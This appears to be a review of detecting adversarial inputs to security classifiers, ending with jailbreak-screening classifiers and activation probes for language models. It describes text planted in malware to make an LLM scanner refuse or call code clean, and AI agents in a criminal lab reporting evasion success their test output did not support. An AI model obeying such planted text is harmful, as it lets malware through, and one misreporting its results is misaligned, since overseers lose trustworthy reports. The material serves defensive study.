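# Detecting adversarial inputs to deployed machine-learning classifiers in security settings

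## Adversarial inputs and the classifiers they target

Adversarial inputs are files, emails, web pages, network traffic or images that an attacker has shaped so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies them. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. Security systems use classifiers to block malware, filter phishing and recognize authorized people's faces, which gives attackers a reason to study them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks as well as simpler models, and the field has grown quickly since.

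Much of that research is on how to build classifiers that attackers cannot fool. Detection is the separate task of noticing attempts to fool a classifier while it is in use.

### From input to decision

DREBIN, a malware classifier for Android apps, follows the usual sequence. Without running an app, it records which permissions, web addresses, text strings and interface components the app contains. Each possible item is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. Training assigns each feature a weight, and the app's score is the sum of the weights of the features present. DREBIN classifies the app as malware if the score is above a threshold and as benign if it is below.

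A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ (the app) into a list of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$, and a function $h$ turns that list into a score $h(x)$. The system blocks the object if $h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Deep neural networks learn their own features instead of using a hand-made list, but they also produce a score and a decision.

Other security classifiers differ mainly in their inputs. A phishing detector may use the address, the text or a screenshot of a web page. An intrusion detection system uses statistics of network traffic, and a fraud model uses the details of a payment. A face-verification system compares a new photograph with a stored one and accepts the person if the similarity score is high enough, so an impostor wants a high score, whereas a malware author wants a low score from a malware detector.

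The threshold sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms. For a malware classifier, the true-positive rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off, and it is especially misleading when nearly all files are harmless, because a scanner that never flags anything is then right nearly all the time.

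### Two definitions of an adversarial input

Research on images usually defines an adversarial input by distance. Take an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, a classifier $f$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Then $x'$ is adversarial if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs, for instance the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance over all the pixels. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance that a claim of robustness covers. Distance serves as a proxy for change in meaning. If every pixel in a picture of a stop sign stays very close to its original value, the picture still shows a stop sign, so "stop sign" is still the right answer and any other answer is an error.

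*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes this as the "standard" threat model for neural networks (a threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do), but says it is unclear how the model applies to deployed systems. For malware, distance from the original file is a poor measure of whether the program still works. An attacker can add two megabytes of harmless code to a small malicious program, making the file very different but just as dangerous, while changing one wrong byte can stop the program from running. The attacker also doesn't need the change to be invisible, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out, because hardly anyone reads the bytes of an attachment before opening it.

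A definition suited to security therefore omits the budget. Under this definition, $x'$ is adversarial if the attacker crafted it to mislead the classifier, the classifier labels it benign, and it still achieves the attacker's goal. For example, a malicious program must still steal passwords, and a phishing page must still persuade someone to enter one.

The boundary of this definition is unclear because it depends on intent, and the defender sees only the file. Malware authors also scramble and compress their code to hide it from scanners that use no machine learning, and such a file may evade a classifier its author never considered.

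### Why a program is harder to change than a picture

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the numerical inputs to the classifier, from the problem space, which contains the actual objects. For images, the two are close. An attacker can set each pixel independently, and can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input move the score fastest, back to the pixels. For an app, the gradient may show that adding a feature would lower the malware score, but not what code to write. Many different programs share the same features, and some combinations of features belong to no working program. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, likewise says that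 gradient attacks on hand-made features work only if the attacker can make the changes in a real file.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on an attacker in the problem space. The first is which transformations are available; adding code to a program, for example, is much safer than removing it. The second is which behaviour must be preserved, which in practice is checked with tests that both the original and the altered object must pass. Third, the altered object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, it must withstand preprocessing, meaning steps outside the classifier that could undo the attack, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code from a program.

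Meeting these constraints has a cost that the attacker cannot fully plan. To add one system call to an app, the attacker must also add valid parameters for it and import whatever it depends on, and these additions are features too. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $T$ the transformation that the attacker applied, the classifier receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features. They follow no gradient and can push the score either way.

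Two theorems in the same work relate real attacks to attacks in feature space. A real attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that satisfies the constraints on features. The converse also requires that the attacker can realise any permitted feature change exactly, which is roughly true for pixels but generally not for software. So a misleading list of feature values does not by itself prove that anyone could build the matching file, but a proof that no such list exists would rule out the file, provided the constraints accurately describe the attacker.

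An experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 suggests that malware classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. They cut working slices of code out of benign apps, choosing slices with features that DREBIN associates with harmless software, and tried each slice in a minimal app to estimate its side effects. They then transplanted slices into malware until its score fell below the threshold. They placed each slice behind a condition that is always false but that program analysis has trouble resolving, so the new code never ran and the malicious behaviour did not change. No slice could add more than one permission, or any permission that Android lists as dangerous.

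Every malicious app that the classifier had originally caught evaded detection after modification, except those that crashed the transplanting software. Injecting the code took under 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000. The result was the same for Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Attackers did have to change more features, but this made little difference in the finished apps, and the researchers conclude that counting changed features overestimates the defence's robustness. Sec-SVM also caught less malware before any attack, detecting 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), compared with 5,330 (90%) for the original classifier.

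The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the classifier, which analyzed apps without running them. Altered apps were counted as working if they installed and started on an emulator. The experiment is good evidence that such attacks are feasible at scale, but it does not show how often they occur.

Because the attack only adds code, one defense is a monotonic classifier, in which an extra feature can raise the malware score but never lower it. Pierazzi and colleagues note that on Windows malware this approach produced many false positives and cut the detection rate by 13% on average. They leave open whether an attacker could evade it by transplanting a little malicious code into a benign app.

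### What the attacker knows and sees

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works from its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the model uses but not its weights.

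A black-box attack depends a good deal on what the system returns. If it returns a score, the attacker can make a change, see the score fall from 0.83 to 0.79, keep the change and try another. Repeating these measurements lets the attacker estimate the gradient. If the system returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can still search along the boundary between the two answers, but each attempt gives less information. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries.

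An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by building a substitute model. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, so the attacker can develop an adversarial input against the substitute, with full knowledge of how it works, and send only the result to the target. This makes detection harder because the defender may see a single input instead of the many similar ones that a trial-and-error search produces.

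*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detection are impractical because outsiders cannot access the gradients, have no ordinary way to query the system, and must work with features that constrain one another tightly. On this view, the practical threat is simple, blind alteration of traffic. The argument is weaker for antivirus products, which an attacker can buy and test against in private. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) supposes that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure as one with gradients, but would try random variations and keep the best.

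White-box tests remain useful because they probe the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues justify theirs by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A related concept is the adaptive attacker, who knows that a defence exists and designs the attack with it in mind. NIST treats knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge, but an attacker may know that a service watches for repeated queries without knowing any of its model's weights.

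### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a classifier that has already been trained. NIST's taxonomy, which treats predictive models such as classifiers separately from generative ones, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attack happens. Poisoning corrupts training, for example by adding mislabelled samples to the training data. Malware classifiers are exposed to it when they are retrained on files that strangers submit. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the attacker corrupts training so that the model responds to a particular pattern, then puts that pattern into an input after the model is deployed.

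In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction and classifies as a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model and uses its outputs to reconstruct its architecture or weights, or to train an imitation. The copy can be useful without being exact. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can plan evasion with nearly white-box knowledge. A burst of odd queries may therefore be the first visible sign of a later evasion attempt.

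### Resisting, detecting and limiting harm

A defender can pursue three aims, and the term "robustness" is often used without distinguishing them. The first is for the classifier to give the right answer despite the attack. The second is for a separate component, the detector, to recognise that an input or series of inputs comes from an attack, whether or not the classifier answered correctly. The third is for the surrounding system to limit the damage from a wrong answer.

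NIST considers three families of methods promising for making classifiers resist adversarial inputs: training on such inputs, averaging the model's answers over copies of the input with random noise added, and formal verification. The last two can yield certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that holds for input changes up to a stated size. All three require extra computation and usually reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. NIST's taxonomy also cites work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

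A classifier is usually part of a larger system, which can limit the harm an attack does. A mail system can open a suspicious attachment in an isolated environment, and a bank can hold a large payment until a person has reviewed it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published attacks, most from a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, and pairs them with design changes that could have reduced the risk without a more robust model. Limiting harm does not reveal who is attacking, however, and a defender who never learns of an attack cannot respond to it.

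A numerical example shows the burden of learning about attacks. Suppose a cloud service scans 10 million files a day for its customers and returns "blocked" or "allowed" for each, and that 1,000 of the files are adversarial. (Both figures are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.) The operator adds a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates refer to attacks on the classifier, so malware that nobody has designed to mislead it counts as an ordinary input.

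The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 adversarial files. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990 files, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 1,050 people working eight hours each. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to keep catching 90% of the adversarial files while its false-positive rate fell to about 0.009%, or one ordinary file in 11,000.

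## Attacks on security classifiers outside the laboratory

Public evidence of attacks on deployed security classifiers consists of a few incidents, some demonstrations by researchers and two large collections of phishing pages. It shows that attackers adapt to classifiers, but gives little idea of how often. For someone designing a detector, the important difference between these attacks is the traces they leave. An attacker who experiments on the live service leaves a series of queries, while one who sends a single crafted file leaves that file, which may look odd. If the attacker experiments on a private copy of the product, the defender sees nothing until the finished attack arrives, and may not notice it then.

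### What gets past phishing detectors

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals use the gradient methods that researchers study. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data on a deep-learning phishing detector that a well-known cybersecurity company had in operation.

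In July 2022, this detector gave roughly 9,000 phishing samples scores close to the decision boundary, so experts had to sort them by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were out of distribution, meaning that they differed from anything in the training set. They looked closely at a small subset of the remaining samples and found tricks that phishers have used for decades, but no evidence that anyone had computed a gradient.

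Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Many of the 9,000 pages may therefore have come from people who weren't thinking about the classifier. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later described the pages as having evaded a commercial detector. This overstates the finding, because a page that the detector passes to an expert can still be caught.

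In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger sample. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of them. After removing error pages and capping the number of near-identical ones, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

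Researchers tested seven phishing detectors that judge a page by its resemblance to known brands, giving them all the same reference images so that none had an advantage. Performance was 20.7% worse than on the curated datasets used in earlier evaluations. PhishZoo, one of the seven, had a detection accuracy of 78.25% but wrongly flagged 93.2% of legitimate pages.

Ji and colleagues then manually examined 6,000 failures. Some pages exploited weaknesses in how a detector's processing steps fit together, some closely resembled the legitimate original, and some had only simple changes to their appearance. This agrees with the earlier finding that simple tricks can evade detection. It is weaker evidence about intent, because phishers are unlikely to have targeted models that researchers retrained for the study. Out-of-date reference images also limited some detectors, since brands redesign their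 logos and pages.

The same researchers altered logos themselves, using white-box attacks among other methods. These attacks also undermined the logo-based detectors and carried over from one detector to another, so ineffectiveness is unlikely to be the reason phishers avoid them. Apruzzese and colleagues explain attackers' choices in economic terms. They argue that real attackers use the method that takes the fewest resources, so they have no reason to try anything more elaborate if changing a page by hand is enough.

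### Repeated queries

Evidence that attackers probe live classifiers is mostly indirect. One example is the design of Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with a co-author at Meta. Each of the system's four layers combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system bases its response on several layers and delays it, so a spammer who changes a message can't easily tell what effect the change had, or even whether a classifier was involved.

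In the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing challenge, participants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and both used fewer than 1,000 queries, the range NIST's taxonomy gives for recent automated attacks.

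The team with the lowest query count took the longest, so the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Detectors that compare each query with earlier ones must also find an attacker's few queries in the traffic of a large service. Researchers have paid little attention to the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

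Neither example documents a crime. Facebook's layers reflect what its engineers prepare for, and the contest rewarded using few queries, which a criminal may not care about if nobody is counting them.

### A single odd input

In August 2026 the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had put text into a malicious script to stop AI-assisted analysis. The group used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine, to download and install further malware. The text was meant for a scanner built on a large language model (LLM), which acts as a classifier when it labels code as safe or malicious. If the scanner had refused to continue after reading the text, it would not have reached the malicious code.

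ESET's researchers found the text by examining the script. They describe its aim but do not report that it worked, or that the target used such a scanner. They infer from the text that the group thought the target might use one. According to ESET, other companies have found similar attempts in malicious software packages. StepSecurity, for example, found text instructing any model that read a package to report it as clean.

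The text was meant to produce no answer rather than a wrong one, an outcome that the usual error rates do not cover. Its effect depends on how the surrounding system handles a missing verdict. If the system allows the file through, a refusal is as useful to the attacker as a "benign" label. If it holds the file and records the refusal, that record draws attention to the attack. ESET therefore advises that a missing output should trigger further checks.

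This is a favourable case for a detector that judges inputs one at a time, because the text had no effect on how the script ran and anyone who opened the file could read it. An attacker who changes a few features of a program does not have to leave anything so conspicuous.

A fraud against a face-verification system caused a much larger known loss. Two people in China got past the face check of a local government's tax system by impersonating someone else. They created a shell company and sent invoices through the system to supposed clients. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million. The case is in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) summarises it for a database of AI vulnerabilities.

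That sum measures the size of the fraud but not the weakness of the classifier, since two people could have collected it after one false match or after hundreds. AVID's entry doesn't include the number of attempts or how the scheme was discovered. The signs the defender could have noticed also differ from those in the ESET case. A successful false match has a high similarity score, just like a genuine match, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. Anything odd would have been in the images or in how they reached the system.

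ATLAS also contains cases that did not involve criminals. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later entry in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses) at the biometrics company iProov defeated remote identity checks in a test environment. A count of ATLAS entries would therefore include both frauds and security tests.

### Testing on a private copy

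Antivirus software classifies files on the customer's computer, so an attacker can test files against a private copy without querying the defender's servers. Two cases show how much an attacker can do this way.

In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that it could get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an endpoint security product whose antivirus component uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. Skylight's researchers, who had analysed the product's engine and model, claimed success with all of the top 10 malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, in a post quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance measured 50% in its own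 tests. CERT points out that, at either rate, an attacker would need little effort to find a file that passed.

Cylance learned of the weakness on 18 July, the day Skylight published it. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reports that Skylight had not warned the company. Before publishing, Skylight's researchers had tested hundreds of malicious files against the classifier, apparently without Cylance noticing.

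Cylance distributed a patch within three days. The patch added controls to detect manipulated features, made the model less likely to give some features too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published bypass but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow others.

Skylight's chief executive said in a press report, collected in the AI Incident Database, that the bypass was, as far as he knew, the first proven attack of its kind on a security company's machine learning. The bypass does not contradict the claim that real attackers avoid adversarial methods, because Skylight was demonstrating a weakness and did not target a victim.

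The second case does involve criminals. In June 2026 Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* described a laboratory where an attacker tested malware against endpoint products, which monitor a computer for malicious files and behaviour. One virtual machine ran Sophos' product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third ran neither, as a control. The attacker also tested against Windows Defender. AI agents helped write and test the malware, but people reviewed the results and decided how to proceed. The project produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques.

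It is uncertain how well these worked. The agents at first reported a high failure rate and, after several rounds, almost universal success, but Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this. Rafe Pilling, the company's director of threat intelligence, suggests in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the models had probably made some of it up. However, Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) states that the same operator later used the laboratory's output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

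Endpoint products combine classifiers with fixed rules and behavioural monitoring. Sophos does not say which component each technique was meant to defeat, so some may have had nothing to do with machine learning. The case is better evidence of criminals systematically testing against the products they expect to meet than of attacks on classifiers in particular.

An unfamiliar machine in a Sophos customer's account exposed the attacker's laboratory by setting off alerts about files in a test folder. The attacker's copy was evidently reporting to Sophos like any other installation. A vendor may therefore be able to see some private testing if its product sends alerts back to it and the attacker leaves that connection open. If the attacker cuts the connection, the vendor has only the finished malware to work with.

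Rapid7's *From a Single Alert to 1,000 Files* (2026) describes another test bench that was also discovered through the attackers' carelessness. One alert led investigators to an exposed server with more than 1,000 files, where attackers had been testing ways to deliver malware, not ways to evade a classifier.

When a classifier runs only on a service's own servers, attackers cannot install a copy, but they can still do most of their testing on a substitute model, where the defender cannot see it.

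### Attacks that nobody reports

These sources include no undetected attacks. Researchers chose to publicize the Cylance bypass, Sophos found the laboratory through a machine that reported to the company, and ESET found publicly readable text. A careful attacker who tested on an isolated copy and sent one unremarkable file would have produced no report. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is, and they probably overrepresent careless attackers.

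The phishing data have a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the detector was uncertain about, so their 9,000 pages would not include any that an attacker had pushed far enough past the boundary for the detector to confidently call benign. Ji and colleagues took their pages from outside reports rather than from the detectors under test, so their sample includes pages that the detectors confidently misclassified, but both samples omit phishing pages that nobody reported.

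For this reason, the absence of gradient attacks from the record is weak evidence that they don't happen. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods that could determine whether this happens. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cites their finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

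Defenders may be unable to tell from a finished file how its author arrived at it, because the same change could come from a gradient, random trials or an experienced person's guess. They often do not need to know, since the file is equally harmful in each case, but the method affects which defences are worth paying for. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that practitioners have given adversarial defences low priority because the attackers they see use simple tactics. This is reasonable given the evidence, but partly circular, because a company that does not look for sophisticated attacks on its classifier will seldom find any.

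## Detectors trained to recognise attacks

The most direct way to look for attacks on a classifier is to train a second model to recognise them. The defender gathers adversarial inputs and trains a detector to tell them from ordinary inputs. The detector learns the differences from these examples, so the defender does not have to identify them in advance. But it may learn only what those particular adversarial examples have in common.

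### Building a detector

Few real attacks on classifiers are publicly documented, so researchers usually generate their own. They run a published attack algorithm against the classifier they want to protect to make an adversarial version of each ordinary input in the training set. This gives them as many labelled examples as they want, but the adversarial ones all come from the same algorithm.

The detector can examine the raw input, such as the bytes of a file, or the classifier's internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network's layers compute between the input and the score. Obtaining activations takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces them. However, a detector that uses them works only with that classifier, so a new version of the classifier generally requires a new detector.

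Like the classifier, the detector produces a score, $g(x)$, and flags the input if $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One way to set $\tau$ is to decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate, run the detector on ordinary inputs that were not used to train it, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. That threshold then determines the detector's true-positive rate. A flag does not identify the input's correct class, so the system still has to block the input, hold it for human review or take some other safe action.

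### Two early designs

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of an image classifier. They first trained the classifier on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and froze its weights. They then trained the detector on 45,000 training images and an adversarial version of each. The classifier was right 91.3% of the time on ordinary test images. The detector was more than 80% accurate against attacks that pushed this figure below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against attacks that pushed it below 10%. People could not see the changes in any of the attacked images.

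Half the images in the detector's test set were adversarial, so random guessing would have scored 50%. If a detector with 90% accuracy on such a set made both kinds of error equally often, it would miss 10% of attacks and flag 10% of ordinary inputs. For the cloud service in the earlier example, that would mean a million false alarms a day and 900 attacks detected.

Performance also depended on which attack the detector was trained on. A second experiment used ten classes of larger photographs. A detector trained on the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient, scored 89% on that attack but 61% on one version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks. Training on the stronger attack does not always work this well, however, as detectors trained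 on DeepFool did poorly against other attacks on CIFAR10.

Detectors trained on large changes to inputs often missed small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports the same weakness in a similar design. Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The rebuilt detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version they could train against a stronger attack caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

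Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, began with groups of inputs. They reasoned that if adversarial inputs followed the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would get them right, so the two distributions must differ. (The argument is loose, since classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs.) A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Theirs uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

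$$\mathrm{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B \right)$$

$A$ is a set of ordinary inputs, $B$ is a batch of suspect ones, $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of functions, and $\bar{f}_A$ and $\bar{f}_B$ are the averages of a function $f$ over the two sets. The formula gives the largest gap between these averages that any function in the family produces. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, and raised an alarm if chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

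The experiments used handwritten digits, medical data and the Android apps used to develop DREBIN. In most cases, the test detected a batch of 50 adversarial inputs in all 200 repetitions. Detecting some attacks took only 10 inputs, and detecting one took 100. One attack on a decision tree for digits changed one pixel on average and went undetected even in batches of 500. About 5% of ordinary batches also raised an alarm, as expected from the choice of threshold.

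The test weakens as ordinary inputs dilute the batch, which severely limits its use on live traffic. In the cloud service example, one file in 10,000 is adversarial, so only about one in 200 random batches of 50 files would contain an adversarial file, along with 49 ordinary ones. Even a correct alarm would not show which file to block. *USAD* (2026) is a recent example of research on statistical detection.

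To detect adversarial inputs one at a time, Grosse and colleagues added a class for them to the classifier and retrained it on data that was two-thirds ordinary and one-third adversarial. On digits, the classifier assigned to the new class over 99% of inputs from the fast gradient method and 84% of those from an attack that changes fewer pixels. It also wrongly assigned about 0.5% of ordinary digits to that class, and its overall accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

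The results on Android malware were much worse. The attack that changes few features still succeeded, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues argue that this makes evasion harder for the attacker, but the Sec-SVM experiment showed that having to change more features can make little difference in practice. However, Grosse and colleagues let the attack change any feature without checking that the app would still run, which made the attacker's task easier than it really is.

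The extra class was more useful against attacks prepared on a substitute model. It caught 98.6% of them when the substitute had no such class but 47.1% when it did, so much of the protection depended on the attacker not preparing for the defence. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated the method with a stronger attack that needs more computation.

### Screening classifiers for language models

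AI companies now use trained detectors to screen the inputs and outputs of large language models. Developers train the language models to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get round the refusals with prompting strategies called jailbreaks. A screening classifier reads the conversation and can block it. Like the scanner in the ESET case, the classifier is often a language model itself.

Such a classifier detects harmful content rather than small changes to an image, but it still counts as an attack detector because its training data include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

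*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the AI company Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It starts from a constitution, a set of written rules listing permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. For every category, a language model that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests generates example requests and answers. These examples are then translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The training set also includes harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attacks.

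Anthropic used this material to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to evade the output classifier, so part of its job is detection in the narrow sense of recognising an attack on another classifier. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. The developers chose the two classifiers' thresholds together to catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on three sets of test conversations.

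Anthropic reported separate results for two versions of the system. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype, told them how it worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works across most questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by the company's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack seemed to succeed, but an implementation error had let text through after the classifier flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

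A later version, with a smaller underlying model and rules on chemical weapons, had a far lower false-positive rate. It blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, whereas the same language model without the classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures come from automated tests, and this version did not undergo thousands of hours of attacks by people.

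### A cheap first stage

Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute, and most conversations are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed. The first change increased it. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because further testing had uncovered two kinds of attack that got past the separate classifiers.

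The developers then split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all attacks in the developers' test data, even though it also causes many false alarms.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the language model that it protects. At token $t$ the probe computes

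$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging over successive tokens keeps one odd word from triggering a flag. The researchers estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

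The probe and the stronger classifier also make somewhat different mistakes, so the system combines their scores for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that reaches the second stage. The table gives Anthropic's figures for four designs. Cost is relative to the first design's screening cost. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
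|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The third design uses much less computation, though some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software. It is less certain that the design is more robust. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, a design that was no better would still have shown at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

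The researchers compare their final refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% in the 2025 work. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the exchange classifier or the probe.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. These probes read only the user's side of the conversation. The task is difficult because harmful requests look like legitimate security work, which looks like ordinary programming. When setting the threshold, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question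 less than half the weight of a missed attack.

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, plainly harmful requests, 26% of conversations that turned harmful over several messages, and 42% of harmful requests that another model had disguised by rewriting them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, missed 21% of the disguised requests and had a slightly lower weighted error overall than the probe, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using either alone, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap.

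One simpler probe, which averaged its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The selected probe instead uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed 3%.

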